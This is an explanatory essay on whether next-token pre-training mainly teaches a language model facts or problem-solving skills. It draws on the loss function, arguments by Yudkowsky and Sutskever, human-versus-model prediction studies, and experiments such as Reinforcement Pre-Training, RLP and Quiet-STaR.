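# Reading or problem-solving? What next-token prediction teaches a language model

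## Next-token prediction and the two views of what it teaches

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, which their companies train in roughly the same order. In the first stage, called pre-training, the model predicts trillions of words of text from the web, books and computer code. Several much shorter stages then turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

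Pre-training is simple to describe, but researchers disagree about what a model learns from it. On the reading view, the model goes through the text much as a student goes through textbooks, and retains a good part of the content. On the exercise view, the text is a supply of small exercises with the answers attached. By improving at trillions of these exercises, the model gradually becomes able to reason and to pick up new tasks, and the facts it learns along the way are closer to a by-product. The two views lead to different expectations about practical questions, such as how often a fact has to appear in the training text before a model can use it, and whether a model could do without most of its facts.

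### Tokens, parameters and the loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 entries. A common word such as "France" is usually one token, and a rare surname three or four. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every entry in the list and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It computes the scores using its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions or even trillions of them. The weights are random before training. The model keeps no copy of the training text, so whatever it learns is stored in the weights.

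Training changes the parameters so as to reduce a single number, the loss. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with the sum running over the positions t = 1 to T.

Here p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, based only on the earlier tokens. A token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, because log 1 is 0, while a token given a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61 (using natural logarithms). Engineers usually divide the sum by the number of tokens to compare texts of different lengths. The text itself contains the right answer at every position, so nobody has to write the answers out. After each batch of text, the training program calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, then shifts it a little in that direction.

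Suppose a document contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and after "is" the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25. The rest is spread over "Lyon", "a" (as in "a city on the Seine") and thousands of other candidates. This position adds −log 0.25 = 1.39 to the loss. If further training raises the probability to 0.5, the position adds only 0.69. The same happens if a school worksheet contains "37 + 48 = 85", with 85 as a single token, and the model's probability for 85 rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Doubling the probability of the correct next token lowers the loss at that position by log 2, or 0.69, whatever the token is.

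A person would answer the two questions differently. They would have to remember the name Paris, because it can't be worked out. Most people would get 85 by adding 7 and 8 and carrying the one, without remembering ever having seen the sum. A model might do the same, or it might have seen "37 + 48 = 85" on so many worksheets that it recalls the answer just as it recalls "Paris". Intermediate probabilities are consistent with either explanation. A model that has learned that the answer must end in 5 and lie between 70 and 110 has four candidates left (75, 85, 95 and 105) and can reasonably give each a probability of 0.25. Once it can narrow the range to between 80 and 100, two remain, and the probability of 85 rises to 0.5. But a model that can't do arithmetic and has only a vague memory of the worksheets could give 85 the same two probabilities.

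So nobody can tell from the loss, or from the correction that follows, whether the model recalled an answer or worked it out. Training pushes up the score of the right token in proportion to one minus its probability, which at the start is 0.75 for both "Paris" and 85. Inside the network, that push tends to strengthen whichever steps were already helping. The model gets better at adding if those were steps of addition, but remembers worksheets more firmly if they were traces of worksheets. The two views disagree because the same correction can have either effect.

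*RLP* (2025) introduces a training signal that closes part of this gap. The model first writes a short piece of reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then predicts the next token. A slowly updated copy of the same model predicts that token without the reasoning, and the reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities. If writing "7 + 8 = 15, carry 1" raises the probability of 85 from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is 0.69. If a thought about France leaves the probability of "Paris" unchanged, the reward is zero. Ordinary pre-training has no such term. Even this reward covers only the reasoning that a model writes down, not any calculation inside the network on the way to a single token.

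Averaging the loss over a whole corpus also hides which abilities have improved. Jason Wei, in *Some intuitions about large language models*, suggests thinking of the total loss as a weighted sum of the losses on an enormous number of tasks, such as grammar, judging the mood of a film review, and mathematics, each with a tiny weight. When the total falls from 4 to 3, the grammar may have been perfect already, and most of the improvement may be in mathematics. One might add that the improvement could instead be in remembering more names.

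In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's measurements of log-perplexity, another name for the average loss per token, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On a test set of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, these losses correspond to a typical probability for the right token of 37%, 40% and 47%, a small rise for so large a change in ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, cautions that such scores also depend on the test data and on how a developer cuts text into tokens. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities emerge mainly through progress on the loss, but concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at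 which value. The loss curve shows that a model gains something useful during pre-training, but not whether it is knowledge or skill.

### The stages after pre-training

A base model, which has only been through pre-training, continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, as if continuing a quiz. Fine-tuning trains it to answer. The most common form uses the same loss as pre-training on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with exemplary answers written by people. This changes the model's parameters so that similar answers become likely.

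In reinforcement learning, the model produces one answer to a problem, or hundreds, and a person, another model or a simple checking program scores them. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of the high-scoring answers become more probable. This requires a way to tell good results from bad ones, but no one has to supply the steps. Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) dates fine-tuning on human demonstrations and reinforcement learning from human preferences to about 2022. In 2025, developers added reinforcement learning on mathematics and code puzzles whose answers a program can verify. Karpathy observes that models trained this way came to break problems into intermediate calculations without anyone showing them how. Sebastian Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* notes that many people now use "mid-training" for a more specialised stretch of next-token prediction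 at the end of pre-training, and "post-training" for everything after it.

In-context learning, by contrast, changes no parameters. The user puts examples, instructions or documents into the prompt, and the model picks up the task or the fact from them for as long as the prompt lasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalled an early case in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Given a list of house prices and floor areas, a model of the GPT-2 period would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the numbers. It did so rather badly, but it had never seen that list before and nobody had trained it to fit lines.

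### Pre-training as reading

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who also led AI work at Tesla, expressed the reading view in a 2025 post that the blog Limboy reproduces. He compares training a model to learning from a textbook. Most of a textbook is exposition, which corresponds to pre-training, where "the model is reading the internet and accumulating background knowledge". Worked problems, in which an expert shows a solution for the student to imitate, correspond to fine-tuning. Practice problems correspond to reinforcement learning. They always give the final answer but usually not the route to it, so the student has to try things until something works. The post's practical conclusion was that developers had given their models plenty of exposition and worked problems, but not nearly enough practice.

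The comparison fits much of what users see. A model can discuss the plot of a novel, the boiling point of a solvent and the causes of a war, and it is natural to suppose this is because it has, in some sense, read about them. The comparison also fits the vagueness of what models know. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 conversation with Patel, Karpathy described the contents of the parameters as a "hazy recollection" of internet documents, like something one read a year ago. A model's answer to a question about a particular book will often be roughly right, but it gets much better if the user pastes in the chapter, because the text is then in something like working memory. Patel's calculation makes the haziness unsurprising. One version of Meta's model Llama 3 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves room for about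 0.07 bits per token, or the answer to one yes-or-no question for every fourteen tokens.

But the student in the comparison can already read. Anyone who opens a chemistry textbook already knows a language, some arithmetic and what an explanation is, and the exposition adds to that knowledge. A model starts pre-training with random parameters and no knowledge of language. It has to learn how to follow a paragraph in the same stage of training, and through the same loss, as it learns the paragraph's content. Pre-training text also includes textbooks, with their worked problems and the answers at the back, so a model meets all of Karpathy's kinds of material before fine-tuning begins. This does not refute the reading view, but even a committed holder of it must allow that pre-training teaches a model how to read as well as what the text says.

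### Pre-training as exercise

In its weaker form, the exercise view holds only that a model cannot predict many tokens without some skill. Wei calls next-word prediction "massively multi-task learning" and gives examples that include a sentence about the capital of Denmark, which requires a fact, a Spanish word to translate, and a first-grade sum, 3 + 8 + 4, which requires arithmetic. Some tokens are easy to predict, and some, such as a stranger's favourite colour, are impossible to deduce. Others are hard because the answer takes work even though all the information is there. Wei's example is a multiple-choice question that asks for the square of ((8 − 2) × 3 + 4)³ / 8. The bracket comes to 22, its cube to 10,648, an eighth of that to 1,331, and the square of that to 1,771,561, which is option C. A model that can do this calculation has almost no loss at that token, while one that has to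 spread its probability evenly over the three options has a loss of about 1.10.

A defender of the reading view can accept this, since readers pick up skills too, and sums and puzzles may be only a small part of the text. Wei also points out that a model would find such a question very difficult if it had to answer without writing any working, so training on the bare answer may not produce the skill. The weaker form establishes that acquiring skills lowers the loss wherever recall falls short. Experiments are needed to find out how often recall falls short and whether the skills carry over from one kind of text to another.

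The stronger form holds that pre-training chiefly produces a learner and that the facts are secondary. In the October interview, Patel suggested to Karpathy that pre-training helps build an entity that can learn better, saying "It teaches meta-learning", that is, learning how to learn. Patel was contrasting this with evolution, which equips an animal to acquire knowledge without giving it the knowledge itself. Amodei's account of the early GPT models tends towards the same view. GPT-1 trained on about a billion words of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds of writing, whereas GPT-2, which trained on a broad range of web text, did generalise. Amodei told Patel that the purpose of so much varied text was to get a model that could handle what it had not seen, rather than to cover particular documents.

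This evidence is only suggestive. A model that has read only novels will also know only what is in novels, so the reading view can explain much of the difference between GPT-1 and GPT-2. The house prices are harder to explain this way, since no document contained the answer. Still, a recollection of one model fitting one line, with results described as "not great", is weak support for a claim about what pre-training mainly does.

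Karpathy does not hold the reading view in its pure form. In the same year as the textbook comparison, Karpathy replied to Patel that pre-training does two unrelated things: the model picks up knowledge, and it becomes intelligent. Karpathy explained the intelligence as small circuits and algorithms that patterns in the text set up inside the network, including those behind in-context learning. Karpathy even suspected that the knowledge gets in the way, and would like to strip much of it out and keep what the interview calls the "cognitive core". If knowledge and skill are unrelated and merely arrive together, a model could in principle have either without the other, and someone could test this.

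The laboratories differ in a similar way when they describe the later stages of training. Pachocki says that pre-training creates the intelligence, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning "elicit the latent capabilities" of the resulting model. Pachocki's example is GPT-4, which could make good use of a chain of thought before anyone built reasoning models on that ability. Jared Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the pre-training loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text, and says that reinforcement learning "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code. The choice of verb is weak evidence of what either means, and the available measurements don't show which description is right. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica,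 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. That training could have taught o3 something new or brought out what the base model could already do, and the pre-training loss would be unchanged in both cases.

### What each view predicts

To get further, we have to ask what an experimenter would expect to find under each view. McCoy, Yao and colleagues took a similar approach in *Embers of autoregression* (2024). They argued that we can predict a model's strategies, and so where it will succeed and fail, from the problem it learns to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. The reading and exercise views share this account of the problem but differ on what solving it requires.

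A person who reads that a certain bridge opened in 1932 can afterwards say when the bridge opened, name a bridge that opened in 1932, or work out that this bridge is older than another. If pre-training is like reading, a model trained on a clear statement of the fact should be able to use it just as flexibly. On the exercise view, the sentence is a dozen or so predictions, and the model can get all of them right by learning to continue that one string of words. Storing the fact in a more usable form lowers the loss only when other documents put the fact differently or rely on it to say something else.

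The same reasoning extends to whole documents. To answer a question about the slope of a line, a model that learned by reading would draw on pages that discuss that line or state the result, while one that learned by practising would draw on pages that work through slopes with other numbers, perhaps in another subject, because the procedure carries over. In the extreme case, the pages need not contain any facts about the world. A simple algorithm can generate endless sequences of nested brackets or sorted lists, which researchers call procedural data. This material offers practice without facts to absorb, so the two views differ sharply on whether a model should gain from starting its training on it. They differ just as sharply on the reverse operation, which moves facts into an external store that the model can consult, so that its parameters no longer have to hold them.

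The amount of training data is a less decisive test. Patel (2026) estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person meets about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while a leading model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions. That ratio is hard to explain if models read as people do. It is less surprising if pre-training has to build the learner from random numbers, since evolution does part of that job for humans. But a defender of the reading view can reply that the model learns very little from each token it reads, and the exercise view alone does not predict how large the ratio should be.

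The table shows both views in their pure forms and uses the stronger version of the exercise view. Someone who agrees with Karpathy that pre-training does two separate things can take entries from both columns. They would expect a model without its facts to lose recall but keep its skills.

| Point at issue | If pre-training is mainly reading | If pre-training is mainly exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Does predicting a token take reasoning? | Seldom. Familiar wording and remembered content are enough for nearly all tokens. | Often enough to shape the model. Many tokens are out of reach without some calculation or inference. |
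| What does it take to store a usable fact? | A clear statement of it, perhaps a few times over. The model can then use the fact in any form. | Many varied occasions on which the fact helps with a prediction. Repeating one wording mostly teaches that wording. |
| Which documents support reasoning? | Documents that state the answer or treat the same subject. | Documents that carry out the same kind of procedure, whatever their subject. |
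| Does data without facts help? | No. It contains nothing to take in and uses up training time. | Yes. Structure alone gives the model something to practise on, and the benefit carries over to ordinary text. |
| What goes when facts move out of the model? | Most of what pre-training supplied, including the understanding that rests on those facts. | Unaided recall. Language and reasoning stay largely intact, and may improve as capacity becomes free. |
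| What can a prompt or later practice add? | A prompt adds information to consult. Problem-solving has to come from later practice, which therefore teaches a great deal that is new. | A prompt can teach a new task on the spot. Later practice mainly strengthens and directs abilities that the base model already has. |
| How should the amount of data compare with a human's? | It should be of the same order as a well-read person's, subject for subject. | It should be far larger, because training also has to build the learner. Once that exists, new tasks should take little data. |

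## Whether predicting a token can require solving a problem

A model can often get a token right from memory, as with "Paris" or a sum that appears on many worksheets. Two arguments from 2023 concern text where memory is little help, and their conclusion is that a good enough predictor would have to solve hard problems. People who hold the exercise view often begin with these arguments, which establish more about the task than about real models.

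### Prime factors and a detective novel

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues against the common assumption that a model that learns to imitate internet text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. He asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything online, and then to consider whether this task could require more ability than the cleverest author has.

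The first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Such a list probably exists somewhere. To write the line "8633, 89, 97", someone picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them. A model predicting the line from left to right gets 8633 first and has to find its factors. Suppose the model has learned only that the smaller prime comes first. That prime can't exceed the square root of 8633, about 93, and the final 3 rules out 2 and 5, which leaves 22 candidates. If the model spreads its probability evenly over them, its loss is log 22, or 3.09. If it can factor the number, its loss is close to zero. Once 89 is given, predicting 97 takes only a division.

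Yudkowsky concedes that no GPT model will manage this for large primes. The example only has to show that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Another example is a list of hashes, each followed by the original text. A hash function turns any text into a short scrambled string, and is designed to be easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

Yudkowsky then turns to more ordinary writing. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that perhaps nobody could have deduced beforehand, and a news story reports events that its author did not foresee. People spend hours polishing text that a model has to predict on the fly. Even mistakes are harder to predict than to make, because a person can get a date wrong without any effort, but predicting the mistake requires knowing which wrong date to expect. Yudkowsky concludes that the models' task is harder than being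 a human, and that it would be surprising if models that learned to do it thought as humans do.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a gentler example in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, recorded the day after GPT-4's release, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever describes a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and a trail of clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and names the criminal. Sutskever argues that a model can only get better at predicting that name by understanding the book better. He calls text "a projection of the world" and argues that a network has to represent the people and events that produced the text to predict it accurately.

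In both examples the author worked in the opposite order from the predictor. The novelist presumably chose the murderer before planting the clues, just as whoever wrote the list chose the primes before multiplying them. But the novel gives a model more ways to predict well without solving the problem. If there are six suspects, a model that has only kept track of the cast has a loss of log 6, or 1.79, on the murderer's name. It may do better because reviews in its training data give away the ending, or because the first person the police arrest in such books is seldom guilty. A perfect deduction would reduce the loss by at most 1.79 at one position in a book of perhaps 130,000 tokens, which is about 0.00001 per token. Suspecting the murderer early could also lower the loss in the preceding chapters.

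### A perfect predictor and a trained one

An imaginary predictor with unlimited computation would achieve the lowest possible loss by using everything that the earlier text implies. It would find the prime factors and identify the murderer. Most of the replies to Yudkowsky address the separate question of whether training gives a real model any of these abilities.

One commenter illustrated the gap between perfect and actual performance with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in a sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program trained on the game can win a third of the time without learning anything about codes. Similarly, a perfect loss on web text is far beyond any human, but the loss GPT-4 reached may require much less. Other commenters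 objected to the comparison with being human, because people also predict what they will see and hear next, and that task has no upper limit either.

A reviewer later complained in a comment under the post that it defends an easy claim, that the training task is prediction, and then concludes a harder one, that the resulting systems are predictors by nature. In the discussion, Yudkowsky settled on a narrower reading, that the loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model has passed human level. This seems right as a description of which way training pushes, but a model may run out of parameters, data or computation long before it gets that far.

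Another comment distinguishes between a model that reasons in order to predict what a person will write, as in the detective example, and one that produces good reasoning by predicting a person who reasons. To tell these apart, one could ask a model directly for the outcome of a news story, then ask it to continue the notes of someone thinking the story through step by step. If the notes lead to better answers, part of the model's ability consists of steps copied from people, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people. Those steps would come from the text, consistent with the reading view, but the model would still need the skill to carry them out on new material. The commenter expected that having models continue a person's reasoning would be the most useful way to apply them to most economically valuable work.

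A critic writing in August 2025 argued that pre-training brings a model closer to what people on the internet would write, whether or not it is true. The likely continuation of "5 + 4 =" is also the true one, but the likeliest continuation of "The solution to this unsolved problem is" is a remark that nobody knows, or perhaps a crank theory from a forum. A model that knew the solution would raise its loss by giving it. A cleverer prompt doesn't help much, because no web text contains such a prompt followed by a correct solution. The critic left open whether a model could combine what many authors know into something that none of them wrote. In an interview with Patel, Sutskever disputed the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance. He suggested that one could ask a sufficiently good model what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person exists.

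This objection concerns the limits of what a base model will write when prompted. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that prediction builds ability, because a model may need considerable skill to predict even a crank's writing well. The critic also accepted that reinforcement learning can go further in subjects where someone can judge the results.

### People against models

*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with now-outdated models at this task before either argument appeared. On a website built for the study, 60 people guessed, one token at a time, how random passages of web text continued. The site revealed the right token after each guess. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million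 parameters, did better than every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap between people and models may have come from the unfamiliar way the text was cut into tokens, because the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

Naming the likeliest token is not quite what models train to do, so Shlegeris and colleagues also tried to estimate a human loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. But if h(x) is a person's probability for token x, and y is the true next token, then

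h(y) = 1 / Σₓ [h(x) / h(y)], with the sum running over all tokens x,

because the probabilities add up to one. It is therefore enough to know how much likelier a person finds one token than another. The researchers showed 54 people the true next token beside one that a small version of GPT-2 had generated, asked how likely each was to be the real one, and estimated the sum from a sample of such comparisons. People came out worse than GPT-2 small. The estimate is rough, since it rests on 120 passages and eleven permitted answers, and people are bad at giving probabilities that match how often they are right.

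These models wrote worse than the people they beat at next-token prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to estimate how likely each one is, using knowledge of rare names and anything else that helps. A model could therefore predict tokens better than people without reasoning well, so a low average loss does not prove that it solves problems. This supports the reading view's expectation that familiar wording and remembered content are enough for most tokens, but it does not settle whether the difficult ones require problem-solving.

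### The training task and the mechanism inside

If we can't settle the matter from the loss, we can look at what forms inside a network. Before GPT-1, OpenAI trained a small network solely to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Sutskever recalled in the conversation with Huang that one of its artificial neurons came to track whether the review was favourable. Tracking the reviewer's opinion evidently helped the network predict characters.

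In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander generalises from such cases by distinguishing the objective that shaped a system from how it works. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but someone doing algebra isn't thinking about having children. According to a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input, yet a person adding two numbers simply follows the steps of addition, such as carrying the one. Likewise, a network that learned by predicting tokens need not contain a table of which token tends to follow which.

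Alexander's example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts line breaks. In text with lines of a fixed width, a break comes when the next word no longer fits. Predicting it therefore requires the number of characters already in the current line and the length of the lines, neither of which is given in the text. Using a separate internal dimension for every possible count would take about a hundred dimensions for a line of a hundred characters, while a single dimension would be too coarse. Claude places the count on a spiral curve in a six-dimensional space, and in effect rotates one curve against another to compare the count with the line length. Remembering old line breaks would be little help, since they fall in different places in every text, so Claude predicts new ones by calculation.

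The calculation is small, though. And the distinction between task and mechanism doesn't by itself favour the exercise view, because training on prediction could also have produced a mechanism for storing and retrieving facts.

### A fixed amount of computation per token

The network's design puts one limit on these mechanisms. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the model can use what the layer below computed for this token and all earlier ones. Predicting a comma therefore uses as many layers as predicting a factor of a large number. Yudkowsky also mentions this limit, guessing that GPT-4 has about 200 steps in a row to predict each token of a text that may have taken its author days to write.

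A long context lets the model do more computation in parallel. By the last page of the detective novel, the model has processed every earlier page, and each position may have contributed something about the suspects. But the top layer's result at one position doesn't feed into the bottom layer at the next, so the number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent steps. This arrangement suits dividing 8633 by each of 22 primes, since the divisions don't depend on one another, but is poorly suited to a proof in which each line depends on the previous one.

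A model can get past this limit by writing, because each token it writes goes back in at the first layer and passes through all the layers again. Sutskever told Huang in the same conversation that asking a network to think out loud had proved extremely effective for reasoning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) examines how much of this benefit comes from the content of the words and how much from the additional passes. On certain problems that divide into parallel parts, transformers trained for the purpose did better when they could produce a row of meaningless dots before answering. The dots carry no intermediate results, so they allow more parallel computation without adding sequential steps. The paper leaves open how often such problems occur in ordinary language and whether ordinary text would teach a model to use this kind of filler.

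The limit counts against the strongest version of the prime-factor argument. When predicting a token takes more steps than the network has layers, ordinary pre-training shows the model an answer it could not have worked out. The correction can teach it to remember that answer or to guess better, but not to do the whole calculation.

### Letting a model think before it predicts

An experimenter can remove the limit by letting the model write out its reasoning before each prediction. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft Research, Peking University and Tsinghua University, did this in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long chains of thought, on the text of 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions.

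At each chosen position, the model receives the text so far and makes eight separate attempts, each consisting of a chain of thought and a final prediction, which may cover more than one token. An attempt scores 1 if its prediction exactly matches the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability of the attempts that scored above the average of the eight and lowers that of the others. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from that position. The main run used 256 positions in each of 1,000 steps, or about two million attempts in total.

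Many tokens are easy to predict without any thought, so the researchers removed those before training. They used a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to compute the entropy of its 16 most likely candidates for the next token at each position in the text. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, and equals −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each candidate. If one candidate has a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. It is 0.69 for two equally likely candidates and 2.77 for sixteen. The researchers discarded the positions with low entropy.

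They used the same measure, this time from the 14-billion-parameter model, to sort positions in 200 held-out samples. Positions counted as easy if the entropy exceeded 0.5, medium if it exceeded 1.0 and hard if it exceeded 1.5. Even the "easy" positions therefore involve real uncertainty, and the test leaves out the tokens that most readers would call easy. The table gives the percentage of tokens that each model predicted correctly.

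| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, predicting directly | 41.9 | 30.0 | 20.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, predicting directly | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, thinking first, before the new training | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| The same model, thinking first, after the new training | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

After training, thinking beat direct prediction by 3.3 to 4.1 percentage points. It produced 8% more correct predictions on easy tokens, 14% more on medium tokens and 16% more on hard ones, so it helped most, proportionally, where direct prediction was weakest. On average the model matched a direct predictor more than twice its size, and its accuracy was still rising when the researchers extended the run to 1,200 steps.

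The third row is perhaps the most informative, because a capable reasoning model did far worse when it reasoned first than when it predicted the token directly. The instruction explains part of the gap, since better wording raised the initial score from 3% to 6% in a separate trial. But the model had learned to solve problems that people set for it, and predicting the next token of a document is usually a different sort of problem. In one example from Dong and colleagues, a passage about calculating the magnitude of a vector breaks off after "go over some". The trained model's reasoning covers the candidates "examples", "steps" and "methods", how teaching material usually proceeds, the headings, and a possible space before the next word. Nearly all of this is about what an author would be likely to write, and very little is about the mathematics of vectors.

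The experiment shows that written reasoning can improve the prediction of uncertain tokens in mathematical text, but the size of the improvement is less certain. The accuracy comparison doesn't include an ordinary predictor trained further on the same problems, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with competition solutions. A model that reasons before settling on one token may also be right more often and still have a higher loss, if it leaves almost no probability for the alternatives. Dong and colleagues point out that they used mainly mathematical documents and began with a model that could already reason.

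The training also modestly improved scores on examination questions, from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge in 285 disciplines, and from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, another broad test. On a set of problems with checkable answers, Dong and colleagues did include ordinary prediction on the same text as a comparison. The original model scored 51.2%, the version that practised thinking 56.3%, and the version that practised ordinary prediction 10.7%. The last version probably scored so low because copying terse published solutions broke its habit of reasoning at length, not because prediction destroyed its mathematical ability.

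### Rewarding the thought by how much it helps

Nvidia's method *RLP* starts from a base model, which removes one of these doubts, and replaces the all-or-nothing score with the gain in log-probability described earlier. After each training step, the copy that predicts without the thought moves 0.1% of the way towards the current model. These updates keep the copy from going out of date, but they are small because the difference in log-probability could shrink to nothing if the copy always matched the current model.

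If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 5% to 20%, the reward is log 4, or 1.39. Under Dong and colleagues' scheme, by contrast, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails all eight attempts about two times in three, and then learns nothing. The graded reward also removes the need to filter out easy tokens, because a thought that doesn't change the probability gets a reward of zero. The Nvidia researchers chose one random token in each document, had the model write 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens before it, and adjusted the parameters only through the tokens of those thoughts.

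They tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 1.7 billion parameters and averaged 30.3% on a set of mathematics and science tests. Further ordinary training on the same text raised the average to 30.9%, while RLP raised it to 36.0%. After identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the three versions scored 39.3%, 39.9% and 42.5%. Because writing so many thoughts takes a lot of computation, the researchers also gave ordinary prediction as much computation as RLP, which let it train on 6 billion tokens against RLP's 170 million. RLP still scored higher, by 43.4% to 38.0% on a slightly different average. It also beat their own version of Reinforcement Pre-Training, by 42.9% to 35.7% with equal computation and by 43.4% to 41.7% with equal text, although on a much smaller model than Dong and colleagues had used.

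The comparison between kinds of text is more interesting for the exercise view. The untrained model averaged 34.2% on this measure. Practice on a curated set of reasoning problems raised the average to 43.4%, practice on academic papers to 41.7%, and practice on web material, which *RLP* describes as question-and-answer pairs from web pages, to 42.1%. Thinking before random tokens of the web material was nearly as good for the model as thinking about selected problems, which suggests that this material contains plenty to think about. But question-and-answer pairs resemble an examination more than the average web page does, so the result may not hold for ordinary web text.

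The length of the thoughts also complicates the result. When the researchers capped them at 64 tokens, the average score was only 11.5%, far below the untrained model's, while a cap of 2,048 gave 42.2%. So the training may have worked partly by teaching the model to write long solutions, which helps on mathematics tests. A larger model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, improved from 42.8% to 61.3% after RLP on only 250 million tokens. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 54% to 79%, while its score on one set of mathematics competition problems fell from 71% to 57%. The model can hardly have learned that much from so little text, so the method probably helped it use knowledge it already had.

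The later *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) trains a model to predict the next sentence instead of the next token, but a base model must first learn to follow instructions. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) first trains a model by ordinary prediction on documents to which a teacher model has added thoughts, then uses reinforcement learning to improve the thoughts the model writes before continuing a passage. *REER-PT* (2026) uses only ordinary prediction and puts the reasoning into the training text. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies the idea to networks that run the same layers several times before each prediction, which lets them take more steps without writing anything.

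*From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) criticises the approach more fundamentally. A document contains only one continuation, and matching it verifies very little. In the passage about vectors, "steps" and "examples" would both have been sensible, so rewarding the model for predicting the word the author chose partly rewards luck. The paper proposes rewarding success at a task instead.

### How much of ordinary text rewards thinking

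A single sentence can involve different kinds of prediction. Wei's (2024) slides, *Intuitions on Language Models*, break up "Biden married Neilia Hunter, a student". Predicting "Hunter" takes knowledge of the world, predicting the comma takes knowledge of punctuation, and predicting "a" takes knowledge of grammar. Next to "student", Wei writes "impossible?". Thinking for longer would not obviously help a model predict any of the four, except perhaps by helping it recall the surname.

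Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) come closest to a measurement in *Quiet-STaR*, a forerunner of both methods. They trained Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write a short thought after every token of a text. A small added component set how much each thought influenced the prediction, and the training favoured thoughts that made the next several real tokens more probable than the other thoughts at that position did. Thinking improved prediction very little on average across all tokens, but it helped disproportionately with difficult ones. Zelikman and colleagues conjecture that additional thought makes little or no difference for most passages of most online text.

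The kind of text mattered here too. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 5.9% to 10.9% after training on technical web pages with a lot of mathematics, and to 8.1% after training on a general sample of the web with a similar set-up. On common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 47.2% with the technical pages and to 42.6% with the general ones. Ordinary text therefore contained some useful practice, though less than technical text.

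Zelikman and colleagues found that the thoughts that helped often worked by recalling information. A thought might recall the name of a theorem that the next line would use, or the fact that making magnesium nitride starts with magnesium, which made it easier to predict that the next words would be about heating the metal. Other thoughts were little more than a draft of the continuation. Dong and colleagues object that rewarding helpful thoughts encourages this shortcut, since a model can earn the reward by putting the target word into the thought. Some of the benefit these experiments attribute to thinking is therefore better retrieval, which a defender of the reading view could cite as support.

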